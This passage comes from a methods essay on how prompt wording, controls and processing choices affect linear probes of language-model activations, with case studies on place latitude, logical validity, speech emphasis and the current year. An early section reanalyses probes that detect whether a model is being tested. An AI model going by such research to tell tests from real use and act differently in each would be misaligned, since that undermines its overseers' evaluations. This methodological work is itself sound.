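Collecting more items can even be misleading. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, calculated 95% confidence intervals from one prompt and one model judging other models' answers. With 2,000 comparisons, only 78% of the intervals contained the average over all prompts and judges, a smaller share than with 100 comparisons. The additional comparisons had narrowed the intervals around the result for one prompt and judge.

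Noël's experiment with Qwen2.5 is an extreme case. With one pair of framings and one block of items, the reliability is 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it to only 0.021, while unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541. Raising it further would require more items as well.

Noël estimates that about nine framings would reach 0.80 if models really differed as much as the published scores suggest. The components for OLMo-2, where the models differed more, give ten. But the crossed design requires treating test framings and ordinary framings as separate samples, which raises the number of test framings needed to 56.

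These estimates are uncertain because they come from so few models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calculates a similar coefficient for safety scores from five models and gets 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879.

### Controls for a score that looks too good

Noël also asked how high a meaningless direction could score. Manek's released prompts use each question twice, once with each answer, and the probe's direction is the average difference between the two. For each question, Noël randomly kept or reversed the sign of the difference before averaging. This shuffles the labels "test" and "ordinary use" without changing the questions, activations or choice of layer.

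Across four Qwen2.5 models and two prompt formats, the shuffled directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. For the 7B model, Manek's score was 0.190, while the shuffled directions averaged 0.220 with one format and 0.203 with the other.

The scoring method is part of the explanation, because it ignores the sign of a direction and takes the best of several dozen layers. The prompts also make the task easy, because those representing tests are multiple-choice questions and those representing ordinary use are requests from real users. A bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words each prompt contains, separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.993. Its most useful words included "choice" and "would" for tests and "write" and "message" for ordinary requests.

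The classifier's 0.993 shows that a direction can separate the two groups without containing anything specific to evaluation, much as Devbunova's standard probe did by detecting layout. This isn't evidence that the classifier is better than the probe, because Noël trained the classifier on the labels of these prompts and the probe came from other data.

As a control for latitude, a researcher can shuffle the training values among the places, retrain the probe, and score it on the true values of the test places. The R² should be close to zero or negative. If the researcher normally searches for the best layer, the control should include the same search. Repeating the control about 20 times would show how much the result varies.

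A second version shuffles latitudes between whole countries, so that every French town gets Japan's average latitude, for example, and every Japanese town gets Brazil's. The test places get the new values too. A probe that can identify countries will still do well, because it only has to learn one number for each. If its R² is as high as with the true latitudes, the original score could have come from identifying each town's country, without any information about where the countries are.

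### Processing choices that papers leave out

When Noël tried to reproduce published scores, the descriptions left several choices open:

- which layers to include in the search
- whether to drop the start-of-text token and tokens that contain only spaces
- whether to shorten long prompts
- which characters mark the end of a line.

Noël wrote 12 versions of the processing that fitted the descriptions. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component. During the project, a different line-ending character changed the tokens and reversed the sign of a main result.

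The prompt format also affected the comparison with shuffled labels. Manek's code contains two formats and no record of which one produced the published scores. Only one Qwen2.5 model beat its shuffled directions by at least two standard deviations with one format, while two different models did with the other.

Chaudhary and colleagues had seen a similar effect with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They tried three chat templates (the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply), and the default template gave a much higher score than the other two.

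Their main result held after the one correction Noël could apply. Taking the best of many layers raises every score, so Noël estimated this increase for each of the 15 models and subtracted it. The correction was typically about 30% of the score, but it hardly varied with model size, and the correlation with size fell only from 0.600 to 0.561. Noël could not run the shuffled-label control because it would have required new activations from models with up to 70 billion parameters. The correction also doesn't show whether the trend would hold under a different framing.

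Manek reported that the best layer for detecting tests moved from late to early as models grew, but this claim was less well supported. When Noël drew new samples of the test items, the best layer typically moved across 26% of the model's depth, and in one case across 83%. Several layers had nearly the same score, so small changes in the data decided which scored highest. Plotting the scores at every layer avoids this problem.

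### From evaluation awareness to entity probes

Noël's figures shouldn't be used as a rule for probes of latitude or year of death. The variance components come mainly from four models of one family, and the model's share of the variance was higher in the two other families, at 3.2% for Qwen3 and 13.1% for OLMo-2. Noël also designed the framings to be varied, so the spread among them may be larger than among the prompts researchers normally write.

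The biggest difference is in the probes. Noël's probe is the difference between two framings, so changing a framing changes the probe. Noël then applied it to prompts with other wording. Researchers train an entity probe on thousands of true latitudes and usually retrain it for each template. Retraining can cancel a template's effect, which may be why adding a question before the name had so little effect in Gurnee and Tegmark's experiment.

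Even without retraining, the effect of wording varies a great deal between tasks. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a probe that detects whether a fact has changed over time. The probe was trained on one question format and then scored the same held-out facts in four others. Its AUC changed by 3.4 points on average and by 6.3 at most. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), probes on trivia questions lost an average of 11.1 points of AUC when the prompt was changed to a minimal one.

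Messing therefore recommends a small pilot study to find out where the variance comes from. For a latitude probe, the pilot could use five templates and a few thousand places.

### Drawing the templates

The first step is to write down which prompts the claim is meant to cover. "English text of up to 30 words before the name, with the activation read at the last token of the name" is specific enough for someone else to add templates. Words after the name can't affect that activation, so the description should leave them out.

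The templates should differ without changing the correct answer. They might include questions, statements, list entries and ordinary prose, with some mentioning location and others not. Kishore suggests six to ten paraphrases and advises having two experts confirm that they are equivalent. Near-identical paraphrases make a result look more stable than it is, and a prompt that changes the task measures something else.

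Messing's results on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, show that one unsuitable prompt can greatly increase the measured effect of wording. With four wordings, accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%, and wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, which caused many answers to run too long and get cut off. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%. Messing excluded the fifth wording because it changed the answer format.

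The same rule would exclude "The Chicago stadium called Fenway Park" from a set of neutral templates. A researcher might still want to test false hints, but should report those results separately.

It helps to write more templates than the study will use and choose among them at random before seeing any probe scores. Language models can do much of the writing. Mizrahi and colleagues generated about 5,000 paraphrases this way and judged 84–90% of them correct, depending on the benchmark. Removing the incorrect ones hardly changed the ranking of models in their experiments, but researchers who use only ten templates in a probing study should check all ten by hand.

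Templates that share parts provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated templates. If a researcher combines six opening sentences with six questions, the 36 resulting templates contain only six independent openings. Noël found that ignoring this structure raised the estimated reliability of the full design from 0.257 to 0.629.

### How many are enough

The number of templates depends on the claim. For the average R² of a single model, the reliability formula is no use, because there are no other models to rank. The researcher needs s, the standard deviation of R² across templates, and an approximate 95% interval for the average is

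average ± t × s/√k

where t is a multiplier from Student's t distribution that is larger for small samples. The last column assumes that s is 0.02.

| Templates | t | Margin, as a multiple of s | Margin if s = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72 | 0.014 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.47 | 0.009 |

Going from three templates to ten cuts the margin by more than two-thirds, while going from ten to 20 cuts the remaining margin by only a third. This margin covers only uncertainty from the choice of templates, which is separate from the uncertainty measured by the bootstrap over places.

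To compare two models, such as Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B, the researcher can subtract one model's score from the other's under each template and apply the same formula to the differences. If a template lowers both scores by the same amount, its effect cancels out.

Ten templates are too few to show that a probe works under almost any template. Suppose that a share p of all suitable templates would push R² below some acceptable level. The chance that ten random templates all avoid this is (1 − p)¹⁰. For p = 0.26 that chance is about 5%, so even after ten successes, a quarter of all suitable templates could still fail. To conclude with 95% confidence that p is below 0.05, a researcher would need 59 random templates to succeed without a failure.

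### Average, worst and best

Here are invented R² scores for one model under ten templates:

0.91, 0.91, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.89, 0.89, 0.88, 0.88, 0.74

The average, 0.88, is a fair estimate of the score to expect from another template of the same kind, but it doesn't show that one template scored only 0.74. If the claim is that the probe is robust to wording, the worst score and the template that produced it belong next to the average. The worst score also matters more if the probe will monitor a model in use, where the researcher doesn't control the prompts.

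The worst score tends to fall as the number of templates rises, so a study with 50 templates will usually report a lower worst score than a study with five, even for the same model. Comparisons of worst scores should use the same templates.

The best score is appropriate for a narrower claim, that latitude is easy to decode under at least one prompt. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend it for developers who will use a single prompt in a product, and advise checking the chosen prompt on new data. Otherwise, the score benefits from luck. If K templates are equally good and their test scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of σ, the best score will be too high by an average of

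E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] × σ

where each Z is a standard normal variable. For ten templates, the first factor is about 1.54, so an error of 0.01 in each score inflates the best one by about 0.015. The inflation is smaller when all the templates share the same test places, because their errors then partly move together.

The researcher should divide the places into three sets, so that the final score doesn't come from places used to choose the template. The first set is for training a probe for each template, the second is for choosing the template, layer and penalty, and the third is for scoring that one choice. If the paper also claims that the probe transfers to new wording, the researcher should keep some templates out of training and selection as well.

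### A reporting table

The example below fills in a reporting table for one published result, from Gurnee and Tegmark's probes on world places. Every row uses Llama-2-70B, a dataset of 39,585 places, a ridge regression probe 60% of the way through the layers, and the activation from the last token of the name, so these details can go above the table. The baselines are Garg's spelling floor and Barenholtz's best result with averaged word vectors.

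| Prompt | Name in prompt | Probe | R² | Baselines without the language model | Name-free control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare name | yes | retrained | 0.911 | spelling 0.61, word vectors 0.59 | at most 0 |
| Question, then name | yes | apparently retrained | about the same, value not given | same | at most 0 |
| Ten random tokens, then name | yes | apparently retrained | clearly lower, value not given | same | not run, about 0 expected |

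The baselines are the same in each row because neither the question nor the random tokens contain information about the place. If the prose varied from place to place, the baselines would need recalculating, and the name-free control would need an actual experiment.

If the missing values were filled in, readers could compare the effect of the question with the margins in the earlier table. A full report would also give an interval for each change from the bare name, and the average and worst scores over all templates of the same type. It would include the processing code, the score at every layer, and the exact strings with their line endings and chat markers. Noël could check the earlier studies only because Chaudhary and colleagues and Manek had released such files.

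## Deciding what the result says about the model's knowledge

Even a complete reporting table doesn't settle whether an author should write "the model knows where Fenway Park is". The author can mistakenly credit the model with knowledge that the prompt or the probe supplied, or mistakenly deny it knowledge because one prompt failed to bring it out. Guarding against one mistake can lead to the other. For example, Sahoo and colleagues' correction for format could also have hidden real information about reasoning.

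### Knowledge that the prompt or the probe supplied

In *Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims*, Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) criticized Gurnee and Tegmark's early work over this kind of unearned credit. They accepted that the revised paper made more careful claims than the version that had spread on social media. Their experiments were meant to show how easily a probe can find an impressive pattern.

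In one experiment, they took places from ten countries in Gurnee and Tegmark's data, added noise to the coordinates and mixed them with many irrelevant random numbers. They fed the result into a small, untrained neural network. A ridge probe on the network's activations still produced a rough world map.

This result is not very surprising, because the coordinates were in the input. Each noisy value was half the true coordinate plus half a random number with a standard deviation of at most 5. If the true latitudes have a standard deviation of 20 degrees, the noise makes up at most about 6% of the variance. Llama-2, by contrast, receives the words "Fenway Park" and no latitude. The experiment still shows that a good score can come from the input, a possibility that spelling floors now measure.

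In their other test, Altmeyer and colleagues trained linear probes to predict inflation from the activations of a small language model, which other researchers had trained to classify statements from the US Federal Reserve. They then tried the probes on invented sentences, some about rising or falling prices and others about rising or falling numbers of birds, including a warning about "dovelation". For comparison, they also fed the probes random noise in place of activations.

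The probe predicted higher inflation for sentences about price inflation than for noise, and lower inflation for sentences about price deflation. It did the same for sentences about birds, though somewhat less strongly. The probe was therefore responding at least partly to words and phrases the two topics shared.

The noise is only a reference point, because it has a mean of zero and a linear probe's average prediction for it is therefore just the probe's constant. The bird sentences are the real test, and they count against the claim that this probe measures what the model knows about inflation. They don't show that the model confuses birds with prices, because the probe outputs a number for every sentence and nothing in its training data would have taught it to ignore birds. A new probe might easily separate the two topics using the same activations.

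*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) shows how to limit a claim after such a test. A "knowledge direction" for detecting lies scored 0.865 on one full dataset, but 0.349 once the researchers removed the part that reflected wording. On a subset where the lies and honest denials had identical text, it scored 0.793 with that part and 0.792 without it. The researchers count only the subset result as evidence. They note that even in the subset, the lies and honest denials answered different questions, so the direction might be detecting the question.

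### Knowledge that a prompt failed to bring out

Haller and colleagues showed with misspelled statements that a model can have trouble with a text even when it has learned the relevant fact. A score can also fail to reflect what the model has learned because the researcher reads the model's output in the wrong place.

*Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) examines a common way to measure a model's confidence, which is to ask the model whether an answer is true and read the probability of the word "True". One software library's default version reads that probability at a point where the model is about to write something else. With this version, the AUC for identifying Qwen3-4B's correct answers was 0.423 on MMLU and 0.185 on TriviaQA. With a prompt that ended just before a choice between "A" and "B", the average AUC for three Qwen3 models on MMLU was 0.129 higher than with the library's method.

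Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a more extreme case. They gave models a set of premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. They wrote 20 texts for each of 30 proof structures, each on a different topic, and paired every text with one valid and one invalid conclusion, for a total of 1,200 trials. The invalid conclusion differed from the valid one by a single change, usually a reversal such as adding "not".

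Qwen3-0.6B answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A linear probe had an AUC of 0.964 on proof structures outside its training set. On their own, these two results would suggest that the model had far more knowledge than its answers showed.

Most of the missing information was in the model's output scores. Before writing a token, a language model gives every possible token a score, called a logit. Villuri and colleagues calculated the margin

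m = logit(YES) − logit(NO)

If the model has to choose between the two words, it answers YES when the margin m is above zero. Every margin was above zero, but valid conclusions usually had higher margins than invalid ones, with an AUC of 0.887. For example, if a valid conclusion has a margin of 3.5 and an invalid one has 2.4, the model answers YES to both, even though it has ranked them correctly. The cut-off of 2.93 that Villuri and colleagues fitted would separate them. Moving the cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81% on proof structures that they had not used to fit it.

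| Qwen3 | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 0.500 | 0.932 | 0.848 |
| Accuracy when limited to YES or NO | 0.500 | 0.923 | 0.943 |
| Accuracy with a fitted cut-off | 0.810 | 0.927 | 0.942 |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The probe's lead over the margin shrinks from 0.076 to 0.008 as the models get larger. The 8B model's written answers are worse than the 4B model's mainly because 113 of them contain neither YES nor NO.

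The prompt affected accuracy by shifting the margins. With four worked examples, Qwen3-0.6B's average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to almost exactly zero, and its accuracy rose to about 81%. The examples largely preserved the order of the margins. Villuri and colleagues also tried 90 combinations of model, wording and answer labels, and found that accuracy depended mostly on how far the average margin was from zero (correlation −0.93). A wording can therefore make a model's answers much worse without greatly reducing its ability to tell valid conclusions from invalid ones.

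A new cut-off can't fix every failure. When the answers were arbitrary letters instead of YES and NO, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 under one order of the options, so it ranked almost every pair of valid and invalid conclusions the wrong way round. Choosing a cut-off also requires either labelled examples or knowing that half the conclusions are valid.

The probe's 0.964 is only partly a measure of logic. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still scored 0.817, compared with 0.962 when the premises were included, presumably because many invalid conclusions sounded implausible. For invalid conclusions that used the same words as the valid one but swapped who did what, the score was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. This result is better evidence that the model had compared the conclusion with the premises.

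### Choosing a fair score for the model's answers

A probe's apparent advantage depends heavily on how the researcher scores the model's output. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) averaged the difference between a model's activations for right and wrong answers to fifty questions, then used the resulting direction to choose among the answers to new questions. For comparison, they calculated how likely the model was to write each answer after the question, adjusted for length, a method often called cloze scoring.

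On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the direction raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from about 46% to 59% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 48% to 80%. On TruthfulQA, Llama's accuracy rose from 28.7% to 80.4%. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the TruthfulQA difference to knowledge that the model fails to use when it writes.

Cloze scoring is a weak test of what a model can say, because a correct answer may be an unlikely string of words and the model can't compare the options. A stronger test shows the model all the options with letters and measures the probability of each letter. Armstrong and colleagues compared their direction only with cloze scoring, so their results don't show whether the direction would also beat this stronger test.

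Simple features of the wording in TruthfulQA, such as negation, also help to identify its correct answers, so a direction trained on fifty labelled examples could reflect some of those patterns. When Armstrong and colleagues used a direction trained on ARC-Challenge instead, the three smaller models gained only 5 to 13 percentage points on TruthfulQA, compared with 38 to 45 from a direction trained on TruthfulQA. The ARC direction also failed to improve answers that a model had written freely. Using it to choose among five answers to each TriviaQA question gave an accuracy of 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer, although a perfect choice would have reached 46.7%.

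Other studies measure how much activations reveal beyond the output. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) reports that controlling for the model's confidence in its output removed an average of 60.3% of a probe's signal across 14 models. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations to output scores raised the AUC for detecting errors on multiple-choice questions by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. On a task that asked whether identifiers existed in a database, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004.

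Knowing which identifier was in the question was enough for an AUC of 0.983 with Qwen, so adding activations could improve it only slightly. An author could conclude from the small gains that activations added little to the other predictors, but not that the activations contained little information about the identifiers or that the model knew little.

### When a probe beats a prompt

A study of speech gives a different result from the logic experiment. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tests whether models can predict from text which words a reader will stress. Software had labelled each word in a collection of audiobooks as not prominent, prominent or very prominent, using pitch, loudness and duration. The model, Qwen3.8 27B, received only the text.

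| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Each word's most common label in the training data | 62.0% |
| Linear probe on the initial word vectors | 62.9% |
| Linear probe on the best layer | 66.7% |
| Prompt without examples | 58.6% |
| Prompt with 500 labelled examples | 62.0% |

The initial vectors don't depend on the rest of the sentence, so the rise from 62.9% to 66.7% shows that the activations contain useful information about context. The prompted answers also contain some of this information. For words that are prominent in some sentences but not others, the probe on the best layer had an average AUC of 0.69 and the prompt with examples had 0.63, compared with 0.52 for the initial vectors.

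Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also checked for a problem like Qwen3-0.6B's bad cut-off. They used up to 500 labelled utterances to try to turn the model's probabilities for the three labels into better predictions, but accuracy rose only from 62.0% to 62.3%. Asking which words a reader would make longest and loudest didn't help either.

The probe's extra 4.7 points could come from information that the model can't report, or from the probe having learned more about how the software assigns labels. Training on 116,263 labelled utterances adjusted the probe's weights to match the software's definition of prominence. The prompt contained at most 500 utterances as text, and the model's weights stayed the same.

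Talman and Chatzikyriakidis argue that the probe is a measuring instrument, so training it on fewer utterances would make it less precise without making the comparison fairer. This is a good defence of the claim that the activations contain the information, especially since the probe on the initial vectors had the same labels. It is a weaker defence of the claim in their title, that models represent more than they can tell, because a model can't report the labels accurately without also working out what they mean.

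The model's errors on emphasis may come mostly from describing a plausible reading of the text instead of the one in the recording. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis think this is the most likely explanation. When two people read the same text aloud, their labels agreed for only 63.8% of words, so a model that described a sensible reading might score little better than 62%.

### Where the studies disagree

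The next table shows how much help each method had in three of the comparisons.

| Comparison | Output score | Labels for the output | Probe score | Labels for the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Qwen3-8B | AUC 0.980 | none | AUC 0.989 | 1,160 trials |
| Science questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | none | 59% | 50 questions |
| Emphasis, Qwen3.8 27B | 62.0% | 500 utterances in the prompt | 66.7% | 116,263 utterances |

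The results for logic and science questions don't contradict each other, because the researchers scored the output differently. Villuri and colleagues compared the model's scores for two stated answers. Armstrong and colleagues used cloze scoring, so their direction may lead partly because this method measures the output poorly. They also used labelled examples only for the direction. Buckmann and colleagues likewise compared trained probes with answers the model gave without labelled examples.

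The studies of logic and emphasis conflict more. Correcting the output closed most of the gap for logic and almost none of it for emphasis, even though the emphasis model was larger, so Villuri and colleagues' trend with model size may not hold for other tasks. But emphasis labels, unlike logical validity, depend on the reader and on the software's cut-offs, so the two results could both be right about their own tasks.

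The property being probed also matters when the probe and the answer are about the model itself. Kazei points out that the model determines whether it refuses a question, so the activations that produce a refusal must encode that outcome. But whether an answer is correct depends on the outside world, and the model need not represent that.

### One year in words, another in grammar

Two prompts that seem to ask for the same fact sometimes test different things. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) used two methods to measure which year a model treats as the current one. The first was to ask directly. The second was to give the model fragments such as "In 1960 there" and look at the next verb. If "was" and "were" are more likely than "is", "are" and "will", the model is treating 1960 as the past. The current year implied by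 the model's grammar is the first year for which the past tense is no longer more likely.

When the prompt contained no date, both methods produced a year within one year of the end of the training data for instruction-tuned models. This agreement alone doesn't show that the methods measure the same thing.

The researchers then put a sentence such as "The current year is 1988" in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. They tested all 351 years from 1900 to 2250 on a version of OLMo2-1B that they had trained with system prompts naming the year. The model stated the year in the prompt 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. For example, when the prompt said 1988, the model answered 1988 but used tenses that implied 2022. A version without this training stated the year in the prompt 50.7% of the time and used matching tenses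 1.4% of the time.

Other models varied widely:

| Model | Stated year matched the prompt | Verb tense matched the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma3-4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma3-12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Gemma3-4B even changed its tenses more reliably than its stated year, so the direct question isn't always the easier one to influence.

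The verb test measures something different from a question about the stated year. A model could repeat a date from its instructions and still continue "In 1990 there" as most of its training text would. Researchers should therefore report the two results separately instead of averaging them as if they came from paraphrases. The same applies to asking a model for Fenway Park's latitude and asking it whether the park is north of Yankee Stadium. It might answer one from a remembered number and the other from what it has read about Boston and New York.

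Changing the model's weights gave further evidence that the two years are separate. Edits aimed at verb tense moved the implied year to within six years of each of eight targets, while the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023. Edits aimed at the stated year moved it to all eight targets and left the implied year between 2020 and 2023.

### What interventions add

Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether Llama-2 uses the information their probes had found by looking for individual MLP neurons whose weights closely matched a probe's direction. In layer 19 of Llama-2-7B, they found a "time neuron" whose activity correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books.

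They gave the model the title and creator of a famous work, followed by "was written in 19", so that the next token should give the decade. They held the time neuron at a fixed value throughout the prompt and repeated this with a range of values. They tested one song, one film and one book, and tried nine other neurons in the same layer for comparison. For all three works, adjusting the time neuron could change the model's most likely next token.

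This shows that the neuron can influence a date when a researcher controls it, but not that the model normally relies on it to date a work. The prompt already contained "19", so the neuron might have made certain digits more likely without representing time. Repeating the experiment with a bus number that starts with 19 would help to test that explanation. An effect on release decades also isn't evidence about whether the model uses the latitude that a probe finds at "Park".

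Gurnee and Tegmark also ran ablations, in which researchers switch off a neuron and measure how the model's predictions change. If ablating a time neuron made predictions of dates worse but left other predictions alone, that would show that the model normally relies on the neuron to predict dates. If nothing changed, the result would be inconclusive. Neither result would show that the model has a coherent timeline. Gurnee and Tegmark "conjecture, but do not show" that such components support a broader causal model of the world.

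Van Adrichem and colleagues used a more specific intervention to study verb tense. In OLMo2-7B, they found a single direction at the last token of the year and replaced its value with that from a prompt containing another year. From layer 4 to layer 22, this changed the model's choice of tense to suit the new year. Random directions and directions in an untrained model did not have this effect.

In one of their controls, the new value came from a four-digit number that wasn't a date, and the swap in early layers also worked more than 90% of the time. In those layers, the direction seems to represent any number that looks like a year. Without this control, they could have described it too narrowly as representing dates.

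A similar test for Fenway Park would replace the latitude part of its activation with the value from a stadium in Houston. If the model uses that information, its output should now place Fenway Park south of Yankee Stadium. The output should still name the Red Sox as the home team, since that fact hasn't changed. A random replacement of the same size would show whether any disturbance could produce the new answer.

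### Three claims, rewritten

"Llama-2-70B knows where places are, however you word the prompt."

With only the name in the prompt, Gurnee and Tegmark's probe had an R² of 0.911 for world places, compared with Garg's spelling floor of 0.61. Putting a question before the name made little difference, but putting ten random tokens there clearly lowered the score. Every prompt contained the name, and the probe results don't test whether the model uses the location information the probe finds. These results fit the following claim: "When the prompt contains a place's name, Llama-2-70B's activations contain more information about the place's location than the spelling does. A linear probe finds this information about equally well with or without a question before the name, but less well after random tokens."

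"Llama-2-70B doesn't know where places in New York are."

The linear probe's R² was 0.359 and the nonlinear probe's was 0.312. The spelling floor was 0.33, with an interval from 0.29 to 0.37. We can't tell from these scores whether the probes and the spelling predictor were right about the same places, or how well the model would answer when asked. The author could write: "At the last token of the name, 60% of the way through Llama-2-70B, probes predicted locations in New York about as accurately as spelling did. We did not test whether the activations add information beyond the spelling, or whether the model can state the locations when asked."

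"Naming a year in the prompt changes what year the model thinks it is."

For the specially trained OLMo2-1B, the stated year matched the prompt in 94.6% of cases and the verb tense matched in 1.7%. The word "thinks" doesn't distinguish between these results, and the experiment doesn't show which one should count as the model's real opinion. A better version would be "Naming a year in the system prompt usually changed the year this model stated, but almost never made its verb tenses match that year."
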